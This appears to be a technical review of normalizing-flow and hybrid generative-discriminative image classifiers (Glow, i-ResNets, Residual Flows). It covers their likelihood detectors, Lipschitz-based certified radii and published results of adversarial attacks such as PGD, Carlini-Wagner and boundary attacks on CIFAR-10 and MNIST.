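# Normalizing-flow and hybrid generative-discriminative classifiers under adversarial attack

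## How a normalizing flow classifies an image and how it can be attacked

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that maps an image to a vector of the same size and yields an exact probability density for the image. Researchers first used flows to model data and generate new samples. Adding a classification rule turns a flow into a classifier that outputs both a label and a density, which measures how typical the image is of the training data. Around 2019, researchers hoped that the density would make such classifiers hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly to make the classifier err.

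An ordinary image classifier, such as the convolutional network ResNet, is discriminative: it models p(class | image) and nothing else. A generative classifier goes the other way round. It models p(image | class) for every class and finds the label with Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,p(k)},$$

where x is the image, y the class and p(y) the frequency of the class in the data. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, illustrate the difference with uncertain decisions. The outputs of a discriminative classifier always sum to one, so an image that fits two classes well and an image that fits neither can both come out at fifty-fifty. The likelihoods p(x | y) separate them, because both are high for the image that fits two classes and both are low for the image that fits neither.

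A hybrid model trains shared parameters on both jobs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, maximize

$$\sum_n \big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n)+\lambda \log p(x_n)\big].$$

The first part is the classification term, which rewards correct labels, and the second is the likelihood term, which rewards a good density estimate. The weight λ compensates for an image having thousands of dimensions and its label only one. Papers use "hybrid" slightly differently. Mackowiak and colleagues reserve it for models that classify with a separate discriminative part, and they call their own model generative. That model is also a hybrid by its training loss, which is a weighted sum of a likelihood term and a classification term.

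### An exact density from an invertible network

Write x for the image, a list of D numbers (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), f for the flow and z = f(x) for the latent vector. The modeller picks a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula converts it into a density for x:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

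The Jacobian ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. Where that factor is large, f maps a small region of image space to a large region of latent space. The small region has the same total probability as the large one, which raises the density there. Training adjusts f to maximize log p(x) on the training images.

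For an arbitrary network with 3,072 inputs and outputs, computing this determinant at every training step costs far too much, and nothing guarantees that an inverse exists. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, solved both problems with the affine coupling layer. The layer cuts its input into two parts, copies one part unchanged, and uses it to scale and shift the other:

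$$y_a=x_a,\qquad y_b=x_b\odot \exp\big(s(x_a)\big)+t(x_a).$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for element-by-element multiplication, and s and t are convolutional networks of any complexity. Since the output still contains x_a, anyone who holds the output can recompute s and t and undo the operation:

$$x_a=y_a,\qquad x_b=\big(y_b-t(y_a)\big)\odot \exp\big(-s(y_a)\big).$$

The layer can be inverted without inverting s or t. Its Jacobian is triangular, with ones and the values exp(s) on the diagonal, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. For example, if the input is (0, 3), s(0) = log 2 and t(0) = 1, the layer outputs (0, 7). The inverse recovers the 3 as (7 − 1)/2, and the log-determinant is log 2, about 0.69.

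One coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the halves. Glow, a later flow that most of the classifiers in this field build on, replaces the swap with a learned mixing of the channels (a 1×1 convolution). The log-determinant of a stack of layers is the sum of the layers' log-determinants, and running the layers backwards inverts the stack. Mackowiak and colleagues note that an invertible network's output must have as many dimensions as its input, and that the network cannot use operations that discard information, such as max-pooling.

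Papers report the quality of the density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by D. Lower is better. Pixel values are whole numbers, so practitioners first add a little noise to make them continuous, then state the density on the original scale of 256 levels. On that scale, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all levels scores 8. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Dinh and colleagues reached 3.49, or about 10,700 bits per image. PixelRNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, reached 3.00.

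### From a density to a label

To obtain a generative classifier, the modeller replaces the single Gaussian in latent space with a mixture that has one Gaussian per class. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, did this in a model named FlowGMM, and Mackowiak and colleagues adopted the construction for ImageNet. If class k has mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, its likelihood is

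$$p(x\mid k)=\mathcal N\big(f(x);\mu_k,\Sigma_k\big)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Bayes' rule puts this expression in the numerator and, once for every class, in the denominator. The determinant depends on the image but is the same for all classes, so it cancels:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{p(k)\,\mathcal N(f(x);\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,\mathcal N(f(x);\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

The volume correction, which is what makes the density exact, therefore has no influence on which label wins.

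A second cancellation follows when all classes share one covariance matrix. Izmailov and colleagues and Mackowiak and colleagues both fix it to the identity. The log-density of a unit Gaussian is −‖z − μ_k‖²/2 plus a constant, and its ‖z‖² part is common to every class. What remains of the log-odds between classes a and b is linear in z:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=(\mu_a-\mu_b)^{\top}z-\frac{\|\mu_a\|^2-\|\mu_b\|^2}{2}+\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

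This is the formula of an ordinary softmax output layer whose weights are the class means. With equal priors the boundary between two classes is the hyperplane halfway between their means, and the latent space splits into cells, one around each mean. Nalisnick and colleagues skip the mixture and put a linear model directly on z, with freely learned weights, which leads to a decision of the same form. (A separate covariance for each class would make the log-odds quadratic, but the Jacobian would still drop out.)

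So the label comes from a deep network with a linear last layer, the same kind of function that adversarial examples fool in other classifiers. The likelihood term shaped f during training, which may matter a good deal, but at test time p(x) does not affect the choice of class. It is used only if the designer adds a likelihood detector, a separate rule that rejects images whose density is untypical of the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues reject an image when its density falls below the lowest value in the training set, minus some slack. Mackowiak and colleagues reject images whose density is unusually low or high. They evaluate the detector by ROC-AUC, which summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, with 100% meaning perfect separation and 50% meaning chance.

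### A one-dimensional example

A one-dimensional flow shows what such a detector can and cannot detect. Let f(x) = 2x, so the stretching factor is 2 everywhere, and let two equally frequent classes have unit-variance Gaussians in latent space with means −1 and +1. The input x = 0.3 maps to the latent value 0.6, where the Gaussian density is 0.111 for the first class and 0.368 for the second. The probability of the second class is therefore 0.368/0.479, or about 0.77. The density of the input is 2 × ½ × (0.111 + 0.368), or about 0.479.

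To get the other label, an attacker has to push x below 0. The density at x = 0 is about 0.484, slightly higher than where the attack started, because the two Gaussians overlap so much that their sum has a single peak at the decision boundary. A detector that rejects the least typical 1% of the training distribution would have a density threshold near 0.027, so it would not flag the crossing.

With the means at −3 and +3, the density is 0.399 at the centre of a class and 0.0089 at the boundary. The boundary density is below the 1% line, which lies near 0.0155, so the detector now flags any input that has only just crossed the boundary.

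| Latent means | Input x | Probability of second class | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 0.5 (centre of second class) | 0.88 | 0.453 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.479 |
| −1 and +1 | 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 0.484 |
| −1 and +1 | 3 (far from all data) | 0.99999 | 0.0000015 |
| −3 and +3 | 1.5 (centre of second class) | 1.00 | 0.399 |
| −3 and +3 | 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 0.0089 |

The detector is most useful in the row for x = 3. Linear log-odds grow without limit as the input moves away from the data, so the classifier is nearly certain about an input unlike anything in training, and only the density shows that the input is unusual.

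Izmailov and colleagues expected real flows to behave like the well-separated case. They draw the class means at random, which puts them about √(2D) apart in D dimensions. For D = 3,072, the means are about 78 units apart, so a typical sample from one class lies about 39 units from the boundary in latent space. Moving it to the boundary lowers the latent log-density by about D/4, or 0.36 bits per dimension. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they did find that paths between images of different classes pass through regions of low density.

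The stretching factor is constant in the toy example, but in a deep flow this factor, the determinant, varies from image to image. It can rise where the latent density falls, so a wide gap between the means in latent space does not guarantee a gap between the classes in image space. A long latent distance also does not imply a large change in the pixels, because f may stretch a tiny change in the image into a long move in z. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) found that the overlapping case was the realistic one on CIFAR-10.

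### Why researchers expected robustness

The main reason was a belief that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold, the thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel combinations that natural images fill. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) calls this the "off-manifold" conjecture. If it holds, a good density model should give adversarial examples low density. A separate detector added to a discriminative classifier might still miss them, since its features can differ from the classifier's, whereas a generative classifier uses a single model for both the label and the density.

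Li and colleagues also explain why a wrong label should be detectable from the likelihood. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the classifier outputs "dog". Either the picture has become ambiguous or, under a perfect generative model, the joint log-density of the image and the label "dog" is significantly lower than for real dogs. They therefore test two density rules, one on p(x) and one on the joint density of the image and its predicted label. The argument depends heavily on the generative model being perfect. In the toy model with means −1 and +1, an input just past the boundary lies one standard deviation from the centre of its new class, and about a third of that class's genuine members lie at least as far out, so neither rule would flag it.

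Invertibility was another reason to think flows might be robust. A discriminative network may ignore whatever does not help with the label, and an attacker can exploit what it ignores or overweights. Fetaya and colleagues point out that a conditional generative model cannot discard any information in its input, which could make it harder to fool. This is strictly true of flows because they are invertible, and Ardizzone (2020) describes them as information-preserving by construction in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. But the classifier need not use all the information preserved in z. With ten classes and a shared covariance, the log-odds depend on z only through the differences between the ten class means, which span at most nine of 3,072 dimensions.

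Early experiments on small tasks gave the conjecture some support. Li and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which are related to flows but give only an approximate density, to classify MNIST digits and to tell airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. They used only two CIFAR-10 classes because their fully generative models scored below 50% on all ten, even without an attack. Under a strong gradient-based attack that could change every pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, four generative classifiers were 67% to 84% accurate on airplanes and frogs. On MNIST, where the same attack could change pixels by up to 0.3, their accuracy was between 2% and 30%. Discriminative models of similar design generally did worse, and attackers needed visibly larger changes to fool the generative ones.

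On MNIST, the detectors caught attacks of size 0.3 and above, which already distort the image visibly. On airplanes and frogs, the density rules missed visible attacks of size 0.1 that fooled the classifier. Li and colleagues attribute this to the crude pixel-wise likelihood of their models, which leaves open whether a better density model, such as a flow, would catch more attacks.

The conjecture also had a known counterexample when Fetaya and colleagues wrote. Gilmer and colleagues had built a synthetic task with two concentric spheres in which a classifier's errors lie on the data manifold itself. Fetaya and colleagues argue that this does not settle the matter for generative classifiers, because an attack may leave the true probability of an input unchanged and still lower the density that the model assigns to it. If the likelihood of the correct class drops and no other class compensates,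 the total density falls and the detector flags the input. Whether another class compensates is an empirical question, and the two versions of the toy example differ on this point.

### How the attacks work

An attack needs a budget that limits the size of the change, since anyone can change a label by replacing the whole picture. The two most common measures of size are L∞ and L2. An L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or all of them a little. For an image with D values, an L∞ budget of ε permits an L2 length of up to ε√D. With ε = 0.05 and D = 3,072, that is about 2.8, so L∞ and L2 budgets can't be compared by their numbers alone.

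Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual L∞ attack. The attacker knows the weights of the network, computes how the classification loss L changes with each pixel, and moves all pixels a small step α in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big).$$

After each step, the projection Π_ε clips the image back to within ε of the original, and the attacker repeats the process many times. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

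The Carlini-Wagner attack, CW for short, has no fixed budget in its usual L2 form. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. In the version that Mackowiak and colleagues give, the attacker minimizes

$$\|x_{adv}-x\|^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{y\neq t} l_y-l_t,\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where l_y is the score of class y. The second part rewards a lead for the target class over its nearest rival and stops mattering once the lead reaches κ. For a generative classifier the scores are the log-likelihoods log p(x | y). The log-determinant appears in every score and cancels in the difference, so the part of the objective that fools the classifier sees only z, just as the label does. With equal priors, κ = 1 asks for a target class e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up.

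The toy model with means −1 and +1 shows how c and κ affect the attack. For an input at 0.3 and the first class as target, the objective is (x − 0.3)² + c·max(4x, −κ). With c = 0.1, the minimum is at x = 0.1, where the classifier is still right, so the attack fails. With κ = 1 and any c above 0.275, the minimum is at x = −0.25, where the target class leads by κ. An attack with too small a c can therefore make a fragile classifier look robust.

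PGD and CW both follow the model's gradients, and they can fail merely because those gradients are uninformative, a defect called gradient masking. The boundary attack uses no gradients, only the classifier's final decision for each query. It starts from an image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class, such as random noise, and takes small random steps that tend to bring it closer to the original image. It keeps a step only if the label stays wrong. After many queries, it reaches a point on the decision boundary near the original.

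In these basic forms none of the attacks takes the likelihood detector into account. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues the attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know that a detector existed. A detection-aware attack targets both. Fetaya and colleagues add a penalty to the CW objective,

$$\max\{0,\,-\log p(x_{adv})-T\},$$

which vanishes as soon as the density is high enough for the detector, with threshold T, to accept the image. Mackowiak and colleagues penalize the squared gap between log p(x_adv) and the median log-density of the training images, because their detector also rejects densities that are too high. The Jacobian, irrelevant to the label, comes back into play through these terms. When Li and colleagues tried an attack on both parts of their own system in a side experiment, it lowered the detection rate but fooled the classifier less often.

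For the boundary attack, Fetaya and colleagues treat "non-image" as an extra class and assign to it everything that the detector rejects. The detector rejects random noise, so they start from a real image of the target class instead. The toy model with means −3 and +3 shows why this matters. Starting at x = 1.5, plain CW with a small κ stops just past 0, where the detector flags the result. A detection-aware attacker must go on to about x = −0.21, where the density climbs back over the 1% line, which takes a change of 1.71 instead of 1.50. If the penalty carries enough weight, a gradient-based attack can also get stuck on the near side of the gap, because every step towards the boundary raises the penalty. The boundary attack starts on the far side and moves inwards until the detector or the classifier stops it, so it never has to cross the gap. With means −1 and +1 there is no gap, so the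 penalty is zero all the way and the attacker needs no extra change to fool the detector.

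## Glow and residual flows with a classification head

Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) added a classification loss to *Glow* to help generate images of a chosen class, not to use the model as a classifier. They made the distribution of the topmost part of the latent vector depend on the class, and added a loss for predicting the label from the second-to-last layer, with a weight of 0.01. In the hybrids below, the weight λ applies to the likelihood term instead, so its values are not comparable with this one. They showed generated images for CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet but, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, did not evaluate the model's predictions.

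### Glow with a linear head

Nalisnick and colleagues put a linear head on the latent vector of a Glow-style flow and named the model the deep invertible generalized linear model, after that head. They knew of no earlier hybrid that used a normalizing flow as its generative part. For ten classes, the head is a softmax layer, and its weights β are the only parameters that the two terms of the objective do not share.

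If an image has a lower density than every training image, the detector rejects it and the system outputs the class frequencies p(y) instead of the linear head's prediction. With ten balanced classes, each probability is about 0.1.

Nalisnick and colleagues stacked 16 Glow blocks for the MNIST digits and 24 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They chose λ as a multiple of 1/D, with D = 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for SVHN. At λ = 1/D, the likelihood term is the average log-density per dimension, so it is on roughly the same scale as the log-probability of the label. To test the detector, they ran the MNIST model on images of letters (NotMNIST) and the SVHN model on images from CIFAR-10. The last column gives the entropy of the output on these unfamiliar images, which is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.303 for ten classes.

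| Training data | λ | Accuracy | Bits per dimension, test images | Bits per dimension, unfamiliar images | Entropy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 99.33% | 81.80 | 87.74 | 0.130 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 99.27% | 1.83 | 5.84 | 2.300 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 97.78% | 1.26 | 6.13 | 2.300 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 95.99% | 1.25 | 6.17 | 2.300 |
| SVHN | 0 | 95.74% | 15.40 | 15.20 | 0.998 |
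| SVHN | 0.1/D | 95.14% | 3.35 | 7.06 | 1.153 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 94.77% | 2.40 | 6.16 | 1.677 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 92.73% | 2.23 | 7.03 | 2.143 |

Without the likelihood term, the flow is useless as a density model, and the SVHN network assigns slightly higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. A very small λ fixes most of this with little loss of accuracy. Large weights reduce accuracy for little gain in density. On MNIST, raising λ from 1/D to 10/D lowers accuracy by 1.8 points and improves the density by 0.01 bits per dimension.

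The entropy of 2.300 on the letters means that the rule rejected practically every letter, since rejected images receive the class frequencies as their output, and those have an entropy close to the maximum. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how confident the linear head was. On SVHN the entropy is well below the maximum at the smaller weights. If Nalisnick and colleagues applied the rule in the same way there, it let a substantial share of the CIFAR-10 images through, although the average densities are far apart.

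They conclude that the model is competitive with discriminative models in accuracy and "more robust to out-of-distribution inputs and non-stationary problems". The non-stationary problem was a regression task in which they trained the model to predict delays on five million flights and tested it on 100,000 flights with a slightly different distribution. The model assigned visibly lower densities to the test flights. Its predictive log-likelihood was better than the best earlier result, although its typical error was slightly larger.

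These results don't show how the model performs under attack, because nobody chose the letters or the CIFAR-10 photographs to deceive it. At λ = 1/D, a letter scores 4.87 bits per dimension worse than a digit, or about 3,800 bits per image. An attacker doesn't have to close that gap, because they start from a genuine digit, which already has a typical density, and only have to stay above the density of the least typical training image. Nalisnick and colleagues also warn that deep generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to familiar data, so the rule has no guarantee even without an adversary.

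### The weight λ as a penalty on the Jacobian

Nalisnick and colleagues also argue that a small λ could make the classifier itself steadier, apart from any detector. The log-determinant in the likelihood term rewards a flow that stretches space, which encourages large derivatives of z with respect to the pixels. Many older regularization methods do the opposite and penalize large derivatives. The connection becomes visible when one writes the objective as the full joint likelihood minus a correction:

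$$\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\log p(x)=\log p(y,x)-(1-\lambda)\Big[\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\Big|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\Big|\Big].$$

Compared with λ = 1, a smaller λ subtracts a multiple of the log-determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues interpret this as a Jacobian penalty with weight 1 − λ that encourages robustness to input variations.

As a defence against attacks, the argument is weak. The penalty exists only by comparison with λ = 1, and for every positive λ training still rewards a larger determinant. Nor does λ control the overall scale of the flow. Suppose one multiplies z by a number s and divides the head's weights by s. The label probabilities stay the same, while the log-density changes by

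$$D\log s-\frac{(s^2-1)\|z\|^2}{2},$$

and the s that maximizes this expression does not depend on λ. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest adjusting the variance of the latent Gaussian so that only the Jacobian term loses weight. The flow can then shrink z uniformly, but the head can enlarge its weights to match, and the classifier is exactly as sensitive as before.

The determinant is also the wrong measure of vulnerability to attack. It is the product of the Jacobian's singular values, the factors by which f stretches different directions at x, and an attacker needs only the largest. For example, a map that stretches one direction a hundredfold and shrinks another a hundredfold has determinant 1.

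In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) report measurements that suggest the opposite of the Jacobian argument. They trained Glow-like classifiers on CIFAR-10, some only for classification and some with a likelihood term of small weight. In the classification-only networks, the largest singular value was about 1,700 with affine coupling layers and 4,400 with additive layers, which shift but do not scale. Adding the likelihood term reduced these values to 77 and 66. Accuracy was between 89.0% and 89.8% in all the networks.

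Their explanation is based on the log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the singular values. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so raising a tiny singular value increases the likelihood more than raising a large one. The Gaussian term penalizes large outputs, which holds the large singular values down. Adding some likelihood training therefore made the network less sensitive, at least around the data. This could be a benefit of the hybrid objective, but it does not require a density model. A direct penalty on the sensitivity of the network and its inverse lowered the largest singular values further, to 15 and 26. Behrmann and colleagues did not test whether either the likelihood term or the direct penalty makes adversarial examples harder to find.

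### Invertible residual networks

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that other kinds of flow might improve on their coupling layers. One candidate was the invertible residual network, or i-ResNet, which Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Invertible Residual Networks*. An ordinary ResNet consists of blocks F(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small convolutional network. Such a block has an inverse whenever g is a contraction, meaning that its Lipschitz constant L is below 1:

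$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad L<1.$$

To recover x from the output y, one starts with y as the guess and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(guess). If g(x) = x/2 and y = 1.5, for example, the correct x is 1. The guesses begin 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.9375, and the error halves at every step. When L is close to 1, the procedure still converges, but more slowly.

The network doesn't need to split its input into halves, so g can be designed freely. Behrmann and colleagues keep L below 1 by rescaling every weight matrix so that it stretches no vector by more than a factor c < 1. Each g in their convolutional networks has three such matrices with activation functions in between. Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed, so L is at most c³.

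The Lipschitz constraint raised the i-ResNet's classification error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 6.69% to 6.78% with c = 0.9. Glow, trained only to classify, had an error of at least 12.36%, compared with 8.03% for an i-ResNet of similar depth and width.

The price is that the log-determinant no longer has a simple formula. If J is the Jacobian of g, it equals an infinite series,

$$\log\det(I+J)=\operatorname{tr}(J)-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J^2)}{2}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J^3)}{3}-\cdots,$$

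which Behrmann and colleagues cut off after a few terms. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, found that a large network learns to exploit the truncation error. In one CIFAR-10 run the estimated density improved to below 0.8 bits per dimension while the true value never got below 3.66. Their remedy is to stop the series at a random point and divide each term by the probability of getting that far, which gives the right answer on average. The resulting model, the Residual Flow, reached 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for Glow. For evaluation they compute 20 terms and estimate only the rest, which makes the remaining noise negligible. A detector could rely on this value, and a detection-aware attacker could too.

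### The residual-flow hybrid

Chen and colleagues then trained hybrids with Nalisnick and colleagues' weighted objective but a different classifier. They attached a branch after every reduction in resolution and another at the end of the network. Each branch applies a convolution and averages the result over all image positions, which leaves 256 numbers. A linear softmax layer classifies the combined output of all branches. The classifier can therefore use intermediate features of the flow, and its log-odds are not linear in z.

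For comparison they built the same hybrid from coupling blocks, with and without Glow's 1×1 convolutions. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these results:

| Block type | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 1/D | Bits per dimension, λ = 1/D | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Bits per dimension, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 89.77% | 87.58% | 4.30 | 67.62% | 3.54 |
| Coupling with 1×1 convolutions | 90.82% | 87.96% | 4.09 | 67.38% | 3.47 |
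| Residual | 91.78% | 90.47% | 3.62 | 70.32% | 3.39 |

At λ = 1/D, the likelihood term lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for the residual hybrid and by 2.2 to 2.9 points for the coupling hybrids, which also had clearly worse density estimates. The ranking was the same on SVHN, where the residual hybrid reached 95.79% accuracy and 2.29 bits per dimension at λ = 1/D. Chen and colleagues conclude that coupling blocks can do either classification or density estimation well, but not both at once. But the coupling blocks also used a different activation function and had no Lipschitz constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the block design.

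Accuracy collapses at λ = 1 because the image term is much larger than the label term. The objective is then the true joint likelihood of image and label, in which the label accounts for at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and a CIFAR-10 image for more than 10,000. Improving the image likelihood by 0.01 bits per dimension gains 31 bits, more than predicting the label perfectly would. On SVHN, even the residual hybrid fell to 58.52% accuracy.

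### What the Lipschitz constraint guarantees

Limiting how far each block can stretch its input seems to protect against small perturbations. Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call it "plausible" that the bounds could help with adversarial robustness. The bounds are explicit, so one can compute what they guarantee.

Let x and x′ be two inputs to a block F(x) = x + g(x). By the triangle inequality, the outputs are at most ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ apart and at least ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ apart. With the Lipschitz constant L for g, this becomes

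$$(1-L)\,\|x-x'\|\le\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le(1+L)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Applying the inequality once per block gives, for a flow f of n blocks and a perturbation δ,

$$(1-L)^n\,\|\delta\|\le\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le(1+L)^n\,\|\delta\|.$$

Now put a linear head on top, with weights β_k and offset b_k for class k. Suppose the classifier assigns x to class a, and write m_k for the lead of class a over class k, that is, (β_a − β_k)ᵀz + b_a − b_k. The perturbation changes this lead by at most ‖β_a − β_k‖(1 + L)ⁿ‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

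$$r=\min_{k\neq a}\frac{m_k}{\|\beta_a-\beta_k\|\,(1+L)^n}.$$

This r is a certified radius, a distance within which no attack can succeed. The fraction m_k/‖β_a − β_k‖ is the distance from z to the decision boundary in latent space, and the upper factor (1 + L)ⁿ converts it into a distance between images.

For n = 100 and L = 0.98, the upper factor is 1.98¹⁰⁰, or about 10^29.7. The networks of Chen and colleagues have a smaller factor, about 10^13.8. They use 48 blocks of three weight matrices and limit the norm of each matrix to 0.98, which lowers L to 0.94. Even with this smaller factor, a latent vector 39 units from the boundary, the distance that randomly drawn class means give for D = 3,072, would have a certified radius of about 6 × 10⁻¹³. One grey level is 0.004 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the certificate covers no change that an ordinary image file can express.

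The calculation also favors the hybrid because the bound leaves out two parts of the model. Chen and colleagues place a normalization layer with freely learned scales before and after every residual block, and they use unconstrained convolutions in the classification branches.

The Lipschitz constants do not restrict the density much either. Behrmann and colleagues proved in 2018 that the log-determinant of n blocks with the same constant L, acting on D dimensions, lies between nD log(1 − L) and nD log(1 + L). For 48 blocks with L = 0.94, the range is about −196 to +46 bits per dimension, while competing flows differ by tenths of a bit.

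A smaller c would tighten the certificate. The classifiers in the 2018 paper have 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, and Behrmann and colleagues report the error for several values of c. The third column below follows from the formula above and covers only the residual blocks.

| c | Largest possible L (c³) | Upper factor for 54 blocks | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 10^12.8 | 6.78% |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 10^9.7 | 6.86% |
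| 0.7 | 0.343 | 10^6.9 | 6.93% |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 10^4.6 | 7.72% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 580 | 8.71% |

Accepting two more points of error strengthens the guarantee by ten orders of magnitude, but it remains too weak. At c = 0.5, a latent distance of 39 would certify changes up to an L2 length of 0.07, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, permits an L2 length of 1.7. Lowering c further reduces accuracy more. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, report that the accuracy of an i-ResNet on CIFAR-10 dropped from 91.44% at a Lipschitz coefficient of 0.9 to 76.74% at 0.1.

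A network whose total Lipschitz constant is at most 1 would give a useful certificate directly, but its successive layers shrink the Jacobian and the network loses expressive power. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes this problem as gradient norm attenuation. The i-ResNet avoids some of it by constraining g rather than F, so each block may still stretch its input by nearly a factor of 2. The constraint is meant to guarantee an inverse, and L = 0.99 does that as well as L = 0.1.

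Designers of residual flows have pushed towards the limit. Chen and colleagues raised c from 0.90 to 0.98 because their unbiased estimator no longer needed a low value. Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai (2021), in *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish*, built g from densely connected layers and derived a tighter bound for their activation function, so that the network could use more of the stretching that invertibility permits. This improved the density on CIFAR-10 from 3.28 to 3.25 bits per dimension. However, a network that uses all the stretching it is allowed is the worst case for a certificate.

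### Coupling blocks and exploding inverses

Glow and the hybrid of Nalisnick and colleagues are built from coupling blocks. Behrmann and colleagues (2021) showed that the Lipschitz bounds of these blocks depend on their type. An additive block computes y_b = x_b + t(x_a), and both the block and its inverse have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + Lip(t). Constraining t controls this bound, as in an i-ResNet. An affine block also multiplies x_b by a scale that depends on x_a, so the derivative of y_b with respect to x_a contains x_b as a factor. Because x_b can be arbitrarily large, an affine block has no global Lipschitz bound in either direction, only local bounds for inputs within a fixed range. The layer constraints of a Glow-style classifier with affine blocks therefore do not guarantee a certified radius, however small.

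The inverse can fail in practice by magnifying rounding errors, a problem Behrmann and colleagues call an exploding inverse. They illustrate it with two-dimensional blocks that multiply the second coordinate by 0.1 and add 0.123456789. Each block is easy to invert on paper, but it shrinks differences in that coordinate by a factor of ten, so inverting it magnifies rounding errors by the same factor. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, little of the original value remains after eight blocks.

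They then passed images through a Glow model pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and tried to reconstruct them from z. Glow reconstructed every CIFAR-10 and SVHN image, but the reconstruction overflowed to infinity for 25% of scene images from Places, 37% of texture images, 39% of Tiny ImageNet images, and all random-noise images. A pre-trained Residual Flow reconstructed images from all of these sets with small errors.

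This matters for the rejection rule, which relies on densities for such unfamiliar inputs. The change-of-variables formula assumes that the inverse exists, and where it fails numerically, the computed p(x) is not a meaningful density. An input that causes this failure might still look atypical enough to be rejected, but this is not guaranteed. The Lipschitz constraint helps because the lower factor (1 − L)ⁿ bounds how much the inverse can amplify small differences.

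Behrmann and colleagues found inputs that the flow reconstructs badly even close to training images. They searched around individual images, within the range of the noise that training adds to the pixel values (less than one grey level). They took the idea from adversarial examples, but their search targets the reconstruction instead of the label.

### Attacks on invertible residual classifiers

Neither hybrid comes with an adversarial evaluation. The experiments in the body of Nalisnick and colleagues' paper include no attack. They use adversarial perturbations only for virtual adversarial training, which penalizes changes in the prediction under small worst-case perturbations. This training helped reduce MNIST error from 6.61% to 0.99% when only 1,000 images had labels. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and density for their hybrids, but no attack. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues mention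 detecting adversarial attacks as a use for density models, but their claim for the hybrid version of their network is that it outperforms Residual Flows at hybrid modelling. It is unclear whether anyone has since attacked these trained hybrids.

The closest published test is that of Bai and colleagues, who attacked an i-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for classification only. They had modified its last layers so that the whole network, including the classifier, was invertible. The output then consists of the class scores and a remainder that holds all the information the scores leave out. The network classified 90.00% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks produced these averages, with the sizes of the changes as L2 lengths:

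| Attack | Accuracy | Change in the image | Change in the latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.98% | 1.73 | 25.3 |
| PGD | 7.71% | 1.52 | 23.9 |
| CW | 7.81% | 0.085 | 1.90 |

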